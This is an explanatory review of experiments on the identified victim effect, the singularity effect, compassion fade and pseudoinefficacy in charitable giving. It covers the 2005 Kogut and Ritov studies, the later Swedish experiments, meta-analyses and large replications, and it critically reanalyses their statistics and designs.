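# Compassion Fade, the Singularity Effect and Pseudoinefficacy: The Experiments and Their Replication Record

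## What the effects claim, and the experiments of 2005

Psychologists study how the number of victims in a charitable appeal, and the way the appeal presents them, affect how much people help. Several experiments have suggested that people give more to one child with a name and a face than to eight children in the same danger, that they feel less as the number of victims grows, and that thinking about people they cannot help makes them less willing to help those they can. These findings run against the expectation that greater need would draw more help, or at least no less.

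The subject goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 distinguished the life of a particular person from a "statistical" life, one among an expected number of deaths. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) set out four reasons why people might spend more to save the particular person. They found strong support for only one, the share of the endangered group that a rescue would save. A child trapped in a well is a group of one, so the rescue saves the whole group. People generally prefer saving a larger share of a small group to saving the same number of people, or more, from a bigger group. Psychologists call this tendency proportion dominance, and it complicates every comparison between one victim and many.

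### The claims and what would refute them

The identified victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a victim presented with details such as a name or photograph than to an unidentified victim. Because the effect concerns information about the victim rather than the number of victims, a clean test compares gifts to one named child with gifts to one unnamed child. Equal gifts in a sample large enough to detect a difference would be evidence against the effect.

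The singularity effect is the tendency to give more help to one identified victim than to a group with the same need. Tests of the effect vary the number of victims and keep the details about them the same. The claim fails if the group receives at least as much help as the single victim.

Compassion fade, which some authors call compassion collapse, extends the comparison to a whole range of numbers. It is the claim that feeling, helping or both decrease as the number of victims rises. Scope insensitivity is the more modest claim that the response stays about the same however many victims there are. Psychic numbing, a looser term that the psychologist Paul Slovic adopted and popularized in this field, covers any weakening of feeling as more lives are at stake. Authors often conflate these ideas. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues,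 2024), for example, introduces compassion fade and scope insensitivity as two names for one phenomenon, but they predict different data. Gifts that stay level as the number of victims rises are evidence for scope insensitivity and against compassion fade, while gifts that rise in proportion to the number are evidence against both.

Pseudoinefficacy is a reduced willingness to help people one can help, caused by awareness of others one cannot help. This may happen because thinking about those others reduces warm glow, the good feeling people get, or expect to get, from helping. An experiment would refute the claim if it gave all donors the same opportunity to help, told only some of them about the people they could not help, and found both groups equally willing to give.

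An invented example separates the possible responses to number. Suppose a donor would give 30 crowns toward treating one sick child, and that treatment costs the same for every child. For eight children the donor might respond in any of four ways:

| Response to number | Total for eight children | Per child |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 240 crowns | 30.00 |
| Diminishing | 85 crowns | 10.60 |
| Flat | 30 crowns | 3.75 |
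| Falling | 20 crowns | 2.50 |

In the diminishing row, the gift grows with the square root of the number of children (30 × √8 ≈ 85), but any curve that rises ever more slowly would show the same pattern. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert et al., 2015) describes a model of this shape, in which each life saved has less value than the one before. Giving per child falls in three of the four rows, so a fall per child is not evidence of compassion fade, which requires the total to fall. A flat total also reveals little about feeling, because a person with only 30 crowns to spare cannot give more, however moved she is.

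What an experiment can show depends a good deal on whether participants can compare appeals and whether their donations are real. In separate evaluation, each participant judges one appeal alone, and the experimenter compares the averages of different groups. In joint evaluation, each participant sees several appeals and can compare them. Donations are real when participants hand over money they have just earned, and hypothetical when they only state a sum.

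Three statistical terms recur below. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a photograph might raise giving for one child but not for eight. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Partial eta squared ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors.

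### One sick child or eight

The singularity effect rests mainly on two papers that Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov of the Hebrew University published in 2005. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, they suspected that earlier researchers had confused the effect of identifying victims with the effect of presenting only one. Identified victims usually come one at a time, so identification might work only for individuals. They reasoned that people perceive a single person as a coherent unit and process information about that person more fully, which leaves more room for emotion.

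Kogut and Ritov's participants read about either one or eight sick children in a medical center whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. Saving the child or children required 1,500,000 shekels (about $300,000 at the time) in donations. The sum was the same in both cases, and the drug would reach all eight children or none, which kept the share of victims saved constant and ruled out proportion dominance as an explanation. For the identified group, Kogut and Ritov used a portrait of eight children with their names and ages. For the identified single child, they cut the same portrait into eight pictures and showed each participant one.

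In this design, a fixed sum saves either one child or eight, so a sensible donor need not give eight times as much to the group. But giving less to the group than to the single child is hard to defend, since the same money does at least as much good and probably far more.

In Study 1, Kogut and Ritov asked 247 students how much they would donate hypothetically, adding the details one at a time. Average offers for a single child were 47 shekels with no details, 26 with an age, 73 with an age and name, and 84 with an age, name and picture. Only the version with the picture differed reliably from the version with no details. For eight children, all four averages were between 43 and 47 shekels.

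Study 2 has become the standard demonstration. It kept only the two extremes, no details or all of them, and Kogut and Ritov assigned 112 students at random to the four resulting conditions. These are the average hypothetical donations in shekels, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| | Identified | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 52.96 (59.46) | 36.06 (69.76) |
| Eight children | 29.95 (32.84) | 45.37 (39.43) |

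The interaction was statistically significant, F(1,108) = 7.12, p = .009, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear about nine times in a thousand if the two factors did not interact. Partial eta squared is 7.12 / (7.12 + 108) = .062, or about 6 percent of the variation. Distress showed the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, students rated their distress at 5.3 for the identified single child, 3.96 for the unidentified one and 4.4 for either group. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ reliably between conditions.

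Each average in the table comes from 30 students or fewer, and most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few generous answers could change any average substantially. The gap between the identified and the unidentified single child, 16.90 shekels, is about as large as its standard error. The printed averages and standard deviations give a Cohen's d of only about 0.26. Kogut and Ritov ran their tests on the logarithms of the donations, a common way to handle skewed data because it reduces the influence of very large values, and on that scale the gap reached significance (p < .034). This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the published tests do not compare the averages that people quote.

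Nearly half of the interaction, in raw shekels, comes from the identified group receiving less than the unidentified group. That difference was not significant, and under the hypothesis, identifying details should have made no difference to donations for groups. Across the identified and unidentified conditions together, a single child did not receive reliably more than a group of eight. A far larger replication by Majumder and colleagues did not find the interaction.

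In Study 3, Kogut and Ritov measured real donations. They paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to put any donation to an Israeli charity for children with cancer in a sealed envelope. All the victims were identified. Students gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one child and 3.22 for eight, a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7 based on the printed figures. This is much better evidence for the singularity effect itself than Study 2 provides, although each condition had only about 40 people.

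### When donors can compare

Kogut and Ritov's second paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), used the full four-way design with real donations. They had paid 153 students 20 shekels each for an unrelated study. The identified single child received 10.71 shekels on average and the identified group 5.03. Without names and pictures, one child received less than eight children did, 6.59 shekels against 8.17, but the difference was not significant. About 10 percent of the students asked to help the identified single child gave nothing, compared with 42 percent of those asked to help the identified group.

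This is the most persuasive result in the two papers, but the identified group did significantly worse than the unidentified one, which surprised Kogut and Ritov. Names and faces apparently made donors less willing to help the eight children. A theory that such details merely fail to help groups does not explain this drop.

Donors might also have favored the single child because eight families sharing a bill of 1,500,000 shekels would each have to find only an eighth of it, which could make the lone child seem worse off. Kogut and Ritov tested this explanation in two ways. They asked 166 other students how likely it was that the money would be found, and the answers did not vary by condition. They then gave 67 students a version with equal cost per child, 200,000 shekels for one and 1,600,000 for eight. The single child still drew more in hypothetical donations, 38.62 shekels against 27.85.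 The difference was smaller and only just significant, but the result makes this explanation unlikely.

Next they let donors compare. Of 185 students, some saw one identified child or a group of seven, as before, and others saw both appeals side by side. With separate evaluation the single child again did better, 9.50 shekels to 5.60. Students who saw both appeals and could divide their money freely gave about the same to each, 2.45 to the child and 3.05 to the group. When students could support only one of the two, the preference reversed: 43 chose the group and 19 the child, and average gifts were 5.29 and 2.29 shekels. (About a third of these 62 students gave no money, so the 43 and 19 must count stated choices and not gifts.)

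Kogut and Ritov attribute the reversal partly to emotion and partly to the difficulty of judging a number on its own. A reader who sees only the appeal for seven children can't tell whether seven is many or few, and responds to whatever emotion the appeal arouses. A reader who also sees the appeal for one child can compare the numbers. Kogut and Ritov cite an earlier finding unrelated to singularity, in which people offered more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when they saw each cause alone, but offered more for the farm workers when they saw both.

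The singularity effect is therefore a difference between groups of donors, none of whom knew what the others had seen. It does not show that people think one child matters more than seven, and most of these students said the opposite when asked directly. Comparison had a drawback, however, because students who saw only the single child gave more (9.50 shekels) than students in the joint conditions gave to both targets combined (5.49 with free division, 7.58 with a forced choice).

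A last experiment asked for hypothetical donations toward a costly education for gifted children. The interaction appeared when the children came from poor families and not when the text did not specify their circumstances, though the test of that difference fell just short of significance (p = .059). Among the poor children without names or pictures, the group drew 72 shekels and the single child 21. Even in Kogut and Ritov's own data, then, a single victim drew more than a group only when the victims were identified. They also cautioned in the first paper that all the victims were appealing young children who belonged, in some sense, to the students' own social group.

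### Whether identification alone raises giving

The singularity effect presupposes that identifying a single victim increases help. Small and Loewenstein (2003) had tested a minimal version of this idea in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. In one study, donors to the housing charity Habitat for Humanity read either that a family "has been selected" for a new house or that it "will be selected", and learned nothing else about the family. Gifts were larger when the family had already been selected.

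Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave the better-known demonstration in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a short survey and then handed them a letter from Save the Children. One version showed a picture and short description of a little girl, and the other gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Participants gave $2.83 on average in response to the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. When they first read a short lesson about this bias, average gifts to the girl dropped to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. In a later study, the averages were $2.38 for the girl, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for both together. Small and colleagues had predicted the low combined figure because they expected statistics to remind donors of the many who will get no help, an explanation close to the later idea of pseudoinefficacy.

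The comparison is flawed as evidence about identification, though. One version described a single girl and the other described millions of people, so identity, number and the share of the problem that $5 could solve all changed together. The difference was also inconsistent within the paper, and two of the four studies showed no overall advantage for the girl. That is unsurprising in one of them, where every participant had read the lesson, but the other used only a warm-up task that put people in a calculating or a feeling frame of mind.

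Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found a correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation is statistically significant but very small, and accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in help. They found the effect reliable mainly for single victims and under favorable conditions, such as a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need.

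Even r = .05 may be too high, because journals more readily publish studies that find an effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalyzed the same studies with a method that corrects for this publication bias. The corrected average was r = .002, with an interval from 0 to .004, and the data were about 15 times as likely under no effect as under an effect.

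Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticizes the method for assigning half of its starting probability to an effect of exactly zero and centering the rest on zero, so that uninformative data leave the estimate near zero whatever the true effect is. This is less of a concern here because the interval is narrow and one of the largest experiments in the set, with 12,802 participants, had produced r = .004 before any correction. A second criticism, harder to dismiss, is that an average near zero can hide real effects in some settings, and Lee and Feeley had identified the settings where this was likely.

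The appeal that Small and colleagues used, a picture of a girl facing hunger, closely fits Lee and Feeley's description. Maier and colleagues repeated that comparison with hypothetical donations and found no effect (partial eta squared was .000, with an interval reaching only .003). A defender of the effect can answer that the original donations were real and that hypothetical ones don't move people to give.

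Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, weaken that defense. They ran two experiments with 3,671 participants in all, as a registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Participants chose between two fixed ways of dividing real money between themselves and one real child in need. In one experiment the researchers varied only whether they had already picked the child, as Small and Loewenstein had done with the family; in the other, some participants also saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph. Where people knew what their choice would do for the child, neither kind of identification raised giving. Every condition involved one child, so the number of recipients could not explain any difference between conditions. Unlike donors responding to an ordinary appeal, participants could not name a sum.

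Identification may still affect what people feel. In several of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or a personal story raised emotion without raising the amount people said they would donate. In one experiment, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer led people to offer less than a plain description of the hospital's work did.

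## Compassion fade: whether feeling and giving fall as victims multiply

In 2005 Kogut and Ritov compared one child with seven or eight, so their experiments could not show where giving begins to fall, or whether it keeps falling as the number rises. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, proposed that the fall begins with the second child. Four of their experiments, all with Swedish students, measured donations. These were the averages in Swedish crowns:

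| Experiment | Donation | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (208 students) | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| 1b (168 students) | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| 2 (107 students) | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 3 (131 students), unrelated children | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| 3, children of one family | Hypothetical | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

### From one child to two

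In experiment 1a, each student read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, about Moussa, a nine-year-old boy in the same position, or about both. The students then circled an amount from 0 to 70 crowns. The amounts were 30 percent lower for two children than for one, and the printed test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.86, a large effect.

Experiment 1b repeated the comparison with 70 crowns that the students had just earned. The difference shrank to three crowns (d of about 0.26). Västfjäll and colleagues report it as significant, t(166) = 1.67, p < .05, but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the unexpected direction. The two-sided p is about .10. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but the result is weak evidence that adding a second child is enough to lower what people actually give.

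Experiment 2 gives firmer evidence. All 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children, in separate blocks and in varying order, and knew that one of their decisions, chosen at random, would be real. Giving showed a clear but small downward trend (F(1,103) = 12.01, p < .001), with eight children receiving 14 percent less than one. In these four experiments giving fell by 12 to 14 percent when the money was real and by 30 to 37 percent when it was hypothetical.

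In experiment 2, Västfjäll and colleagues also recorded activity in a cheek muscle used in smiling. Average activity, in standardized units, was 0.41 for one child, 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight, and students with more activity tended to give more. Activity in a muscle used in frowning was highest for eight children but showed no significant trend. Signs of pleasant feeling therefore weakened as the number of children rose, while signs of distress did not. Västfjäll and colleagues count the smiling activity as a sign of compassion, which they define as a mainly pleasant feeling that draws people toward others. They also allow that it may reflect the warm glow people expect from helping, which is more plausible because few people smile out of pity for a starving child.

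Statistical analyses in the same paper suggest that donations fell because people felt less pleasant about giving. In experiment 1b, however, the students rated how they felt about donating only after they had decided what to give. Giving generously may have made them feel better, so the feeling could be a cause or a result of the giving.

### Eight children as one family

People may respond strongly to a single person because they see that person as a unit. Experiment 3 tested whether they respond just as strongly to a group that forms a unit. Some students saw separate photographs of two or eight children, and others saw the same children together in one photograph, with text calling them a family. The family of eight drew 32.1 crowns, as much as a single child, while eight unrelated children drew 20.0.

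Calling the children a family probably raised donations more than showing them in one photograph did, because Kogut and Ritov had also shown their eight children in one portrait and still found low donations. But the word "family" may have made the children seem needier as well as more unified. Students rated the eight children's need at 3.8 out of 5 when they were a family and 2.9 when they were not, and a poor household with eight children does sound worse off than eight children from different homes.

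The experiment was also small, with about 26 students per condition. Västfjäll and colleagues report a linear decline for the unrelated children, but their statistic, F(4,126) = 4.25, compares all five conditions, including the families, and does not isolate that decline. Even if the results are taken at face value, the family framing only kept the response from falling, since eight children still drew no stronger a response than one child.

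In a fourth study, 559 Oregon students chose between hypothetical emergency plans, one of which was a gamble with 150 lives. About half accepted the gamble, but only 34 percent did when its better outcome included the death of one named engineer. The share was 33 percent with two engineers and 40 percent with three.

### The pooled evidence

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. When there were more victims, people said they would help less and did help less. They also expected to feel less good about helping and were less convinced that it would make a difference. The number of victims had no significant effect on empathic concern, meaning feeling for the victims themselves. This fits the readings from the smiling and frowning muscles, and it makes "compassion fade" a somewhat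 misleading name.

The samples averaged only about 140 people, so publication bias could have inflated these results, as it apparently did in research on identified victims. Large single experiments are therefore especially valuable.

Big natural disasters often attract a great deal of money, which seems hard to reconcile with compassion fade. Västfjäll and colleagues answer that disasters are sudden and vividly reported, whereas hunger and poverty are chronic. According to the review *Epidemiology of compassion*, the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues also found no significant association between chronicity (the likelihood that suffering will continue or recur) and helping. News coverage may still explain the difference in giving.

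### Larger tests

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's Study 2 online with Americans and kept 1,835 of them for analysis. Of these, 930 were in the four original conditions, and the rest saw identified children whom the text described as American or Russian. Everyone imagined having just earned $5 and chose a whole number of dollars to give. The averages were:

| | One child | Eight children |
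|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | $2.85 | $2.70 |
| Identified | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Identified as American | $2.94 | $2.80 |
| Identified as Russian | $2.58 | $2.22 |

In the original four conditions (the first two rows), the interaction was no longer significant (F(1,926) = 0.19, p = .67). The identified single child drew three cents more than the identified group, a d of about 0.02 (interval roughly −0.17 to 0.20). Kogut and Ritov's reported averages imply a d of about 0.48 for the same comparison. Ratings of distress and sympathy did not depend on the number of children either.

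The use of hypothetical money is unlikely to explain the failure, because Kogut and Ritov's Study 2 also used it, and in the Swedish experiments the fall was larger with hypothetical money than with real.

The $5 limit is a more serious problem. Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum, whereas Majumder and colleagues' scale ruled out very generous answers, and about 36 percent of participants chose the maximum for the children described as American. Still, the scale was sensitive enough to show a preference for American over Russian children (d = 0.24, p = .002), so it would probably have shown an effect of the original size. The $5 limit didn't apply to the ratings of distress and sympathy, though they also had a maximum score.

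Israeli students in 2005 may also have responded differently from American online workers in 2019, and the replication can't rule this out. But if the effect depends so much on who takes part, it is a poor basis for general advice to charities.

There may still have been a very small singularity effect. Across all eight conditions, participants gave about 17 cents more to a single child than to a group (d ≈ 0.09). This difference just missed significance (p = .067) and came largely from the Russian children.

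Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had already reported two experiments that found no effect of the number of victims. In the first, 924 Americans read an appeal for one single mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother alongside the millions. They then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. The number of mothers made no significant difference to their feelings, donations, support for government aid or willingness to volunteer.

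The mothers in that appeal all had children to feed, so even the single-victim version involved more than one person. The second experiment, with 1,085 people, used Rokia as the single victim. The version about many victims had the same wording, except that "girls across the East African country of Kenya" replaced her name. Each text appeared with a child's photograph, with a map or with no image. Donations again did not depend on the number of victims (F(1,1079) = 0.002, p = .96), and neither did feelings.

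Donating from a prize one may never win is a weak substitute for donating money one already has. The donation question in the first experiment may also have been insensitive, since it showed no preference for American over Kenyan mothers. The question about feelings did show that preference, but no effect of number. Hart and colleagues calculated that each experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of .11 or more, so the experiments could have missed a much smaller one.

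Other recent results, which Majumder and colleagues list, are mixed, and few of them show a clear fall:

- Moche and colleagues (2022), a team that included Kogut and Västfjäll, found a weak singularity effect in Israel. In Sweden they found a sign of it in what people said they would give but not in actual donations.
- Moche and colleagues (2023) found that three adults drew more help than one.
- The CORE Team and Feldman (2023) found that people donated larger proportions when more children needed help.
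- Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2024) found that empathy depended on how much pain each person suffered and not on how many people suffered it.

The last of these is pure scope insensitivity. Together with the larger experiments, these results suggest that a flat or slightly rising response is more typical than a falling one, at least for the group sizes psychologists usually test.

### Limited feeling or deliberate suppression

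Psychologists have offered two main explanations for compassion fade. The first, which Slovic has long defended, is that people have a limited capacity to feel. They can picture one child and attend to her closely, but when they try to take in several, their attention and mental images weaken, and so does their emotion. The second is that a group would arouse strong emotion, but people suppress it because they expect that caring about so many would cost them money and distress them.

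In 2011, Cameron and Payne tested two explanations for compassion fade. If people suppress their feelings to avoid the cost of helping, compassion should fall with more victims only when people expect to be asked for help. If people have a limited capacity to feel, it should fall either way. The 120 participants read about one child or eight from Darfur, and half learned beforehand that they would have to say how much they would donate. That half felt more compassion for one child than for eight. The pattern reversed in the other half, as the suppression account predicts.

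Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated Cameron and Payne's experiment with the same materials and 1,177 Americans. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who favor the limited-feeling account and were therefore testing its rival. The team pointed out that the original experiment had only about 30 people per condition, and that its compassion scale included a question about whether giving money was appropriate, which could have made everyone think about donating.

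In the new data, expecting a request did not change the effect of the number of children (F(1,1173) = 0.01, p = .91). People felt more compassion for eight children than for one whether or not they had been warned of a request (d ≈ 0.28). Their mood also worsened more after they read about eight. Hypothetical donations were slightly but not significantly higher for eight children.

The experiment is a less decisive test of suppression than its size suggests, because the warning barely changed whether people expected a request. Only 41 percent of those who received no warning said they had not expected one, compared with 33 percent of those who were explicitly warned. Hagman and colleagues therefore regrouped participants by what they said they had expected. Those who expected a request felt more compassion, not less, and compassion was still higher for eight children than for one.

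Hagman and colleagues conclude that Cameron and Payne's experiment alone cannot refute the account based on limited feeling. That is fair, but their own data fit that account just as poorly. Both explanations were proposed to explain a fall in compassion, and in their data compassion rose. This finding does not depend on the failed warning, and the researchers had reason to expect the opposite.

### Several appeals at once

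Nearly all of these experiments used separate evaluation, showing each person a single appeal. Meier (2023) notes in *Compassion for all* that Butts and colleagues excluded joint evaluation from their meta-analysis, and concedes that separate evaluation poorly matches the settings in which people actually give.

Compassion fade usually disappears when people can compare groups of different sizes. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments in which 1,348 people saw a series of appeals for groups of up to 12 victims. They gave more to the larger groups, whether the appeals came in ascending or random order and whether or not they saw an overview of all the appeals first. Participants may have guessed what the researchers were studying because the numbers varied so visibly, but donors who compare real appeals also notice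 the numbers.

Västfjäll and colleagues' experiment 2 is an exception, because the same students saw all three group sizes and still gave less to eight children. This may be because they saw eight appeals in a row with the same group size before it changed, which would have made the numbers harder to compare.

In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) tested whether people would favor a medical project that treated one identified patient over one that treated three unidentified patients. One experiment was about children with cancer and the other about COVID-19. In both, people did not prefer the single identified patient when they judged one project alone, when they rated both, or when they had to choose. The task may have encouraged calculation, since participants divided a hypothetical budget between projects, more like administrators than donors.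 Even so, a strong preference for the single victim should have appeared at least when people saw one project alone.

To study giving outside the laboratory, Meier collected data on 64,024 campaigns from GoFundMe, a crowdfunding website that displays many campaigns side by side. Software counted the people in each campaign's main picture, and Meier estimated how that number related to the money raised, controlling for category, description and other campaign features. None of 256 estimates showed a significant negative effect, though they all come from the same campaigns and so are one result checked in many ways. Among campaigns with at most twelve people in the picture, most estimates were gains of about $25 per additional person, against an average total of $4,390. In the published version, *Compassion for All* (2024), Meier reports that the gain shrank as the number of people rose (a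 concave effect).

The data have a more basic limitation as evidence about compassion fade, because Meier counted the people in the picture, not the people the money would help. A photograph of five people may accompany an appeal for one of them, and a large family may raise more money because it has more relatives and friends to ask. Meier advises anyone raising money for a sick child to show the whole family, even though the child is the only patient.

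## Pseudoinefficacy: how victims who cannot be helped affect the wish to help

Compassion fade concerns victims whom a donation could help, but donors usually also know of people their money will not reach. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) proposed that awareness of these people spoils the good feeling of helping and so makes donors less willing to help anyone. They drew partly on an older finding about refugees, which later researchers could reproduce only in part.

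### Water for refugees

In 1994 more than a million people fled Rwanda, many of them to camps in Zaire where cholera was spreading. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small country choosing among several programs. Two programs would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

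The students compared each refugee program separately with a plan to repair roads and a plan to create jobs in their own country, on a scale from −6 (strong preference for the domestic plan) to +6 (strong preference for the refugees). The program in the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the large camp −0.20. When asked directly at the end which camp was the better place to save lives, 44 percent of the students chose the smaller, 14 percent chose the larger, and 42 percent had no preference.

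In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whichever camp it went to. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large ones 59 percent. These figures leave out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, since they had a good reason to prefer small camps.

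Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called this pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one. Similarly, saving 4,500 people may seem to matter less when many more are in danger.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 American and British participants. The second experiment replicated in both samples, with a partial eta squared of .62 in one and .24 in the other, against .55 in the original. The first experiment failed to replicate in three samples, each of which showed a significant effect in the opposite direction (.06, .21 and .13, against .14 in the original). Participants in these three samples preferred to save 4,500 people in the larger camp.

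Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including the way participants compared the programs and a wish to put their own country first. The wording may also matter. In the original first experiment, students learned only how many people were in each camp, while in the second they also read how much of the need for water the plane would meet. In one pair of scenarios, the plane raised the share of need met from 5 to 50 percent in the small camp and from 5 to 7 percent in the large one. People may well value an intervention less when they read that it barely reduces the problem. A larger number of people left without help doesn't seem to have this effect on its own, which gives little support to the theory that victims who cannot be helped weaken the wish to help.

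### Small shares, useless help and people out of reach

Proportion dominance, the preference for saving a larger share of a group, is the usual explanation for the refugee results. It appears to depend on how much people think their help achieves. In two studies in Erlandsson's doctoral thesis, *Underlying psychological mechanisms of helping effects*, the perceived usefulness of helping accounted for the preference, while sympathy and distress did not. When people saw one project alone, the share of victims saved was also the easiest to evaluate of the seven appeal features Erlandsson tested in 2021.

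Donors may also hold back because they believe their help will actually be useless, or even harmful. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered whether students feared that scarce water would start a riot in the large camp, or that people there would soon catch cholera again. Either fear would be a sensible reason to favor the small camp. But only one student mentioned a riot, and seven mentioned infection, several of whom gave it as a reason to favor the large camp.

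In pseudoinefficacy, the donor knows that her money will feed a particular child, but she wants to help less because other children, whom she cannot help, are also hungry. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that pseudoinefficacy also differs from proportion dominance. The refugees who got no water were part of the problem the program was meant to solve, so their number was somewhat relevant. In the pseudoinefficacy experiments, participants usually read that the other children were beyond help, which should have made those children irrelevant. It is harder to show that donors respond to this distinction, because every child left out also lowers the share of children helped.

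### Feelings about the children left out

Only the first experiment in the 2015 paper measured giving. Ninety-four Swedish students received 70 crowns in coins and a letter from Save the Children. Some read about one child, either Rokia or Moussa. Others read about both and learned that their donation would go to one or the other. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 crowns on average, compared with 20.2 among those who read about both (t(92) = 2.12, p < .05).

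According to the description of the procedure, students put their coins in an envelope, but the paper's discussion calls these donations hypothetical. The design is a bigger problem because it allows other explanations for the result. The letter left open which child would benefit, and uncertainty alone may put donors off. In the compassion fade experiments of 2014, donors also gave somewhat less for two children than for one, even when they could help both. Students who saw two children rated their donation as slightly less likely to make a real difference (2.1 against 2.4 on a five-point scale, p = .08), so some may have doubted that it would do much good.

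The remaining experiments measured feelings, mainly the warm glow that people expected from giving. In the second, 104 students read about a girl called Nayani. Those who saw her alone rated their expected warm glow at 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. Those who saw her with six children they could not help rated it at 2.5, and they also felt less compassion for the child they could help (3.2 against 4.1). A third group was told that they could help one of the seven children, but not which one, and rated their warm glow at 2.9. Uncertainty about who would be helped therefore can't explain the lower ratings in the group that knew Nayani would get the help. However, the six other children appeared in faded black and white, which may itself have made the page gloomier.

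The third experiment used a national sample of 543 Americans and showed all the children in the same way. Each person first rated one of five appeals on a scale from 0 to 100, and then rated the other four. These are the average ratings of warm glow:

| Children helped | Children left out | Share helped | First appeal only | All five appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 100% | 54.9 | 53.6 |
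| Two | None | 100% | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Two | One | 67% | 60.4 | 51.4 |
| One | One | 50% | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| One | Six | 14% | 47.1 | 45.4 |

On the first appeal, average warm glow from helping one child was 54.9 when no children were left out, 50.8 when one was, and 47.1 when six were. Västfjäll and colleagues mark all three averages as significantly different from one another, but the printed averages, standard deviations and group sizes do not support this. Those figures give a Cohen's d of about 0.24 and a two-sided p of about .065 for the difference between 54.9 and 47.1, which would be significant only in a one-sided test. The difference between 54.9 and 50.8 would not be significant in either a one-sided or a two-sided test (two-sided p of about .33).

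The appeals for two children also showed the opposite of the predicted effect. Warm glow rose from 55.8 to 60.4 when a third child was left out, though this difference could easily be due to chance (calculated p of about .34). The test across all five groups was only just significant, and much of the variation between the groups came from that 60.4.

The ratings of all five appeals are much stronger evidence. Comparing each person with herself removes the large differences between people who generally give high ratings and people who generally give low ones. Warm glow was about eight points lower for the child with six others than for the child alone, and the two-child appeals now differed in the predicted direction. But participants could see what changed from one appeal to the next. The averages in this column also follow the share of children helped, which falls from 100 percent to 14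 percent, so proportion dominance predicts the same order.

Proportion dominance also predicts the order of the ratings in the fourth pair of experiments, which tested 143 students in a classroom and 48 in a laboratory. The students rated appeals in which they could help six children, then two, then one, with one child left out each time, and finally an appeal for one child alone. Warm glow fell over the first three appeals and was highest for the last. Västfjäll and colleagues consider this impressive because students could see that the last two appeals each helped one child, so they had no need to change their rating. But everyone saw the appeals in the same order, and the last one may have come as a relief after three that each left a child without help.

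### Shapes and unpleasant pictures

If children who cannot be helped reduce warm glow because they make people feel bad, other unpleasant things should also reduce it, and neutral things should not. The fifth pair of experiments tested both predictions.

In the first study, 148 people saw one child they could help, shown alone, with six children they could not help, or with six plain shapes. Warm glow was lower when the six children were shown than when the child appeared alone (t(96) = 2.31, p < .03). The shapes made no significant difference, so a crowded page is unlikely to explain the drop. People who felt worse about the six children tended to expect less warm glow (r = .32), but feelings about the shapes were unrelated to it.

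The second experiment, with 104 students, replaced the shapes with six unpleasant photographs, including one of a shark. The students rated these photographs as negatively as they rated the six children, and warm glow dropped in both conditions.

This result is the best evidence that bad feeling can lower expected warm glow. It is also the only one in the paper that proportion dominance can't explain, since a photograph of a shark doesn't change the share of children helped. But it makes the name "pseudoinefficacy" harder to justify. The photograph has no bearing on whether one's help is effective, so the effect may have little to do with efficacy, real or imagined. People may just be in a bad mood that affects whatever they rate next.

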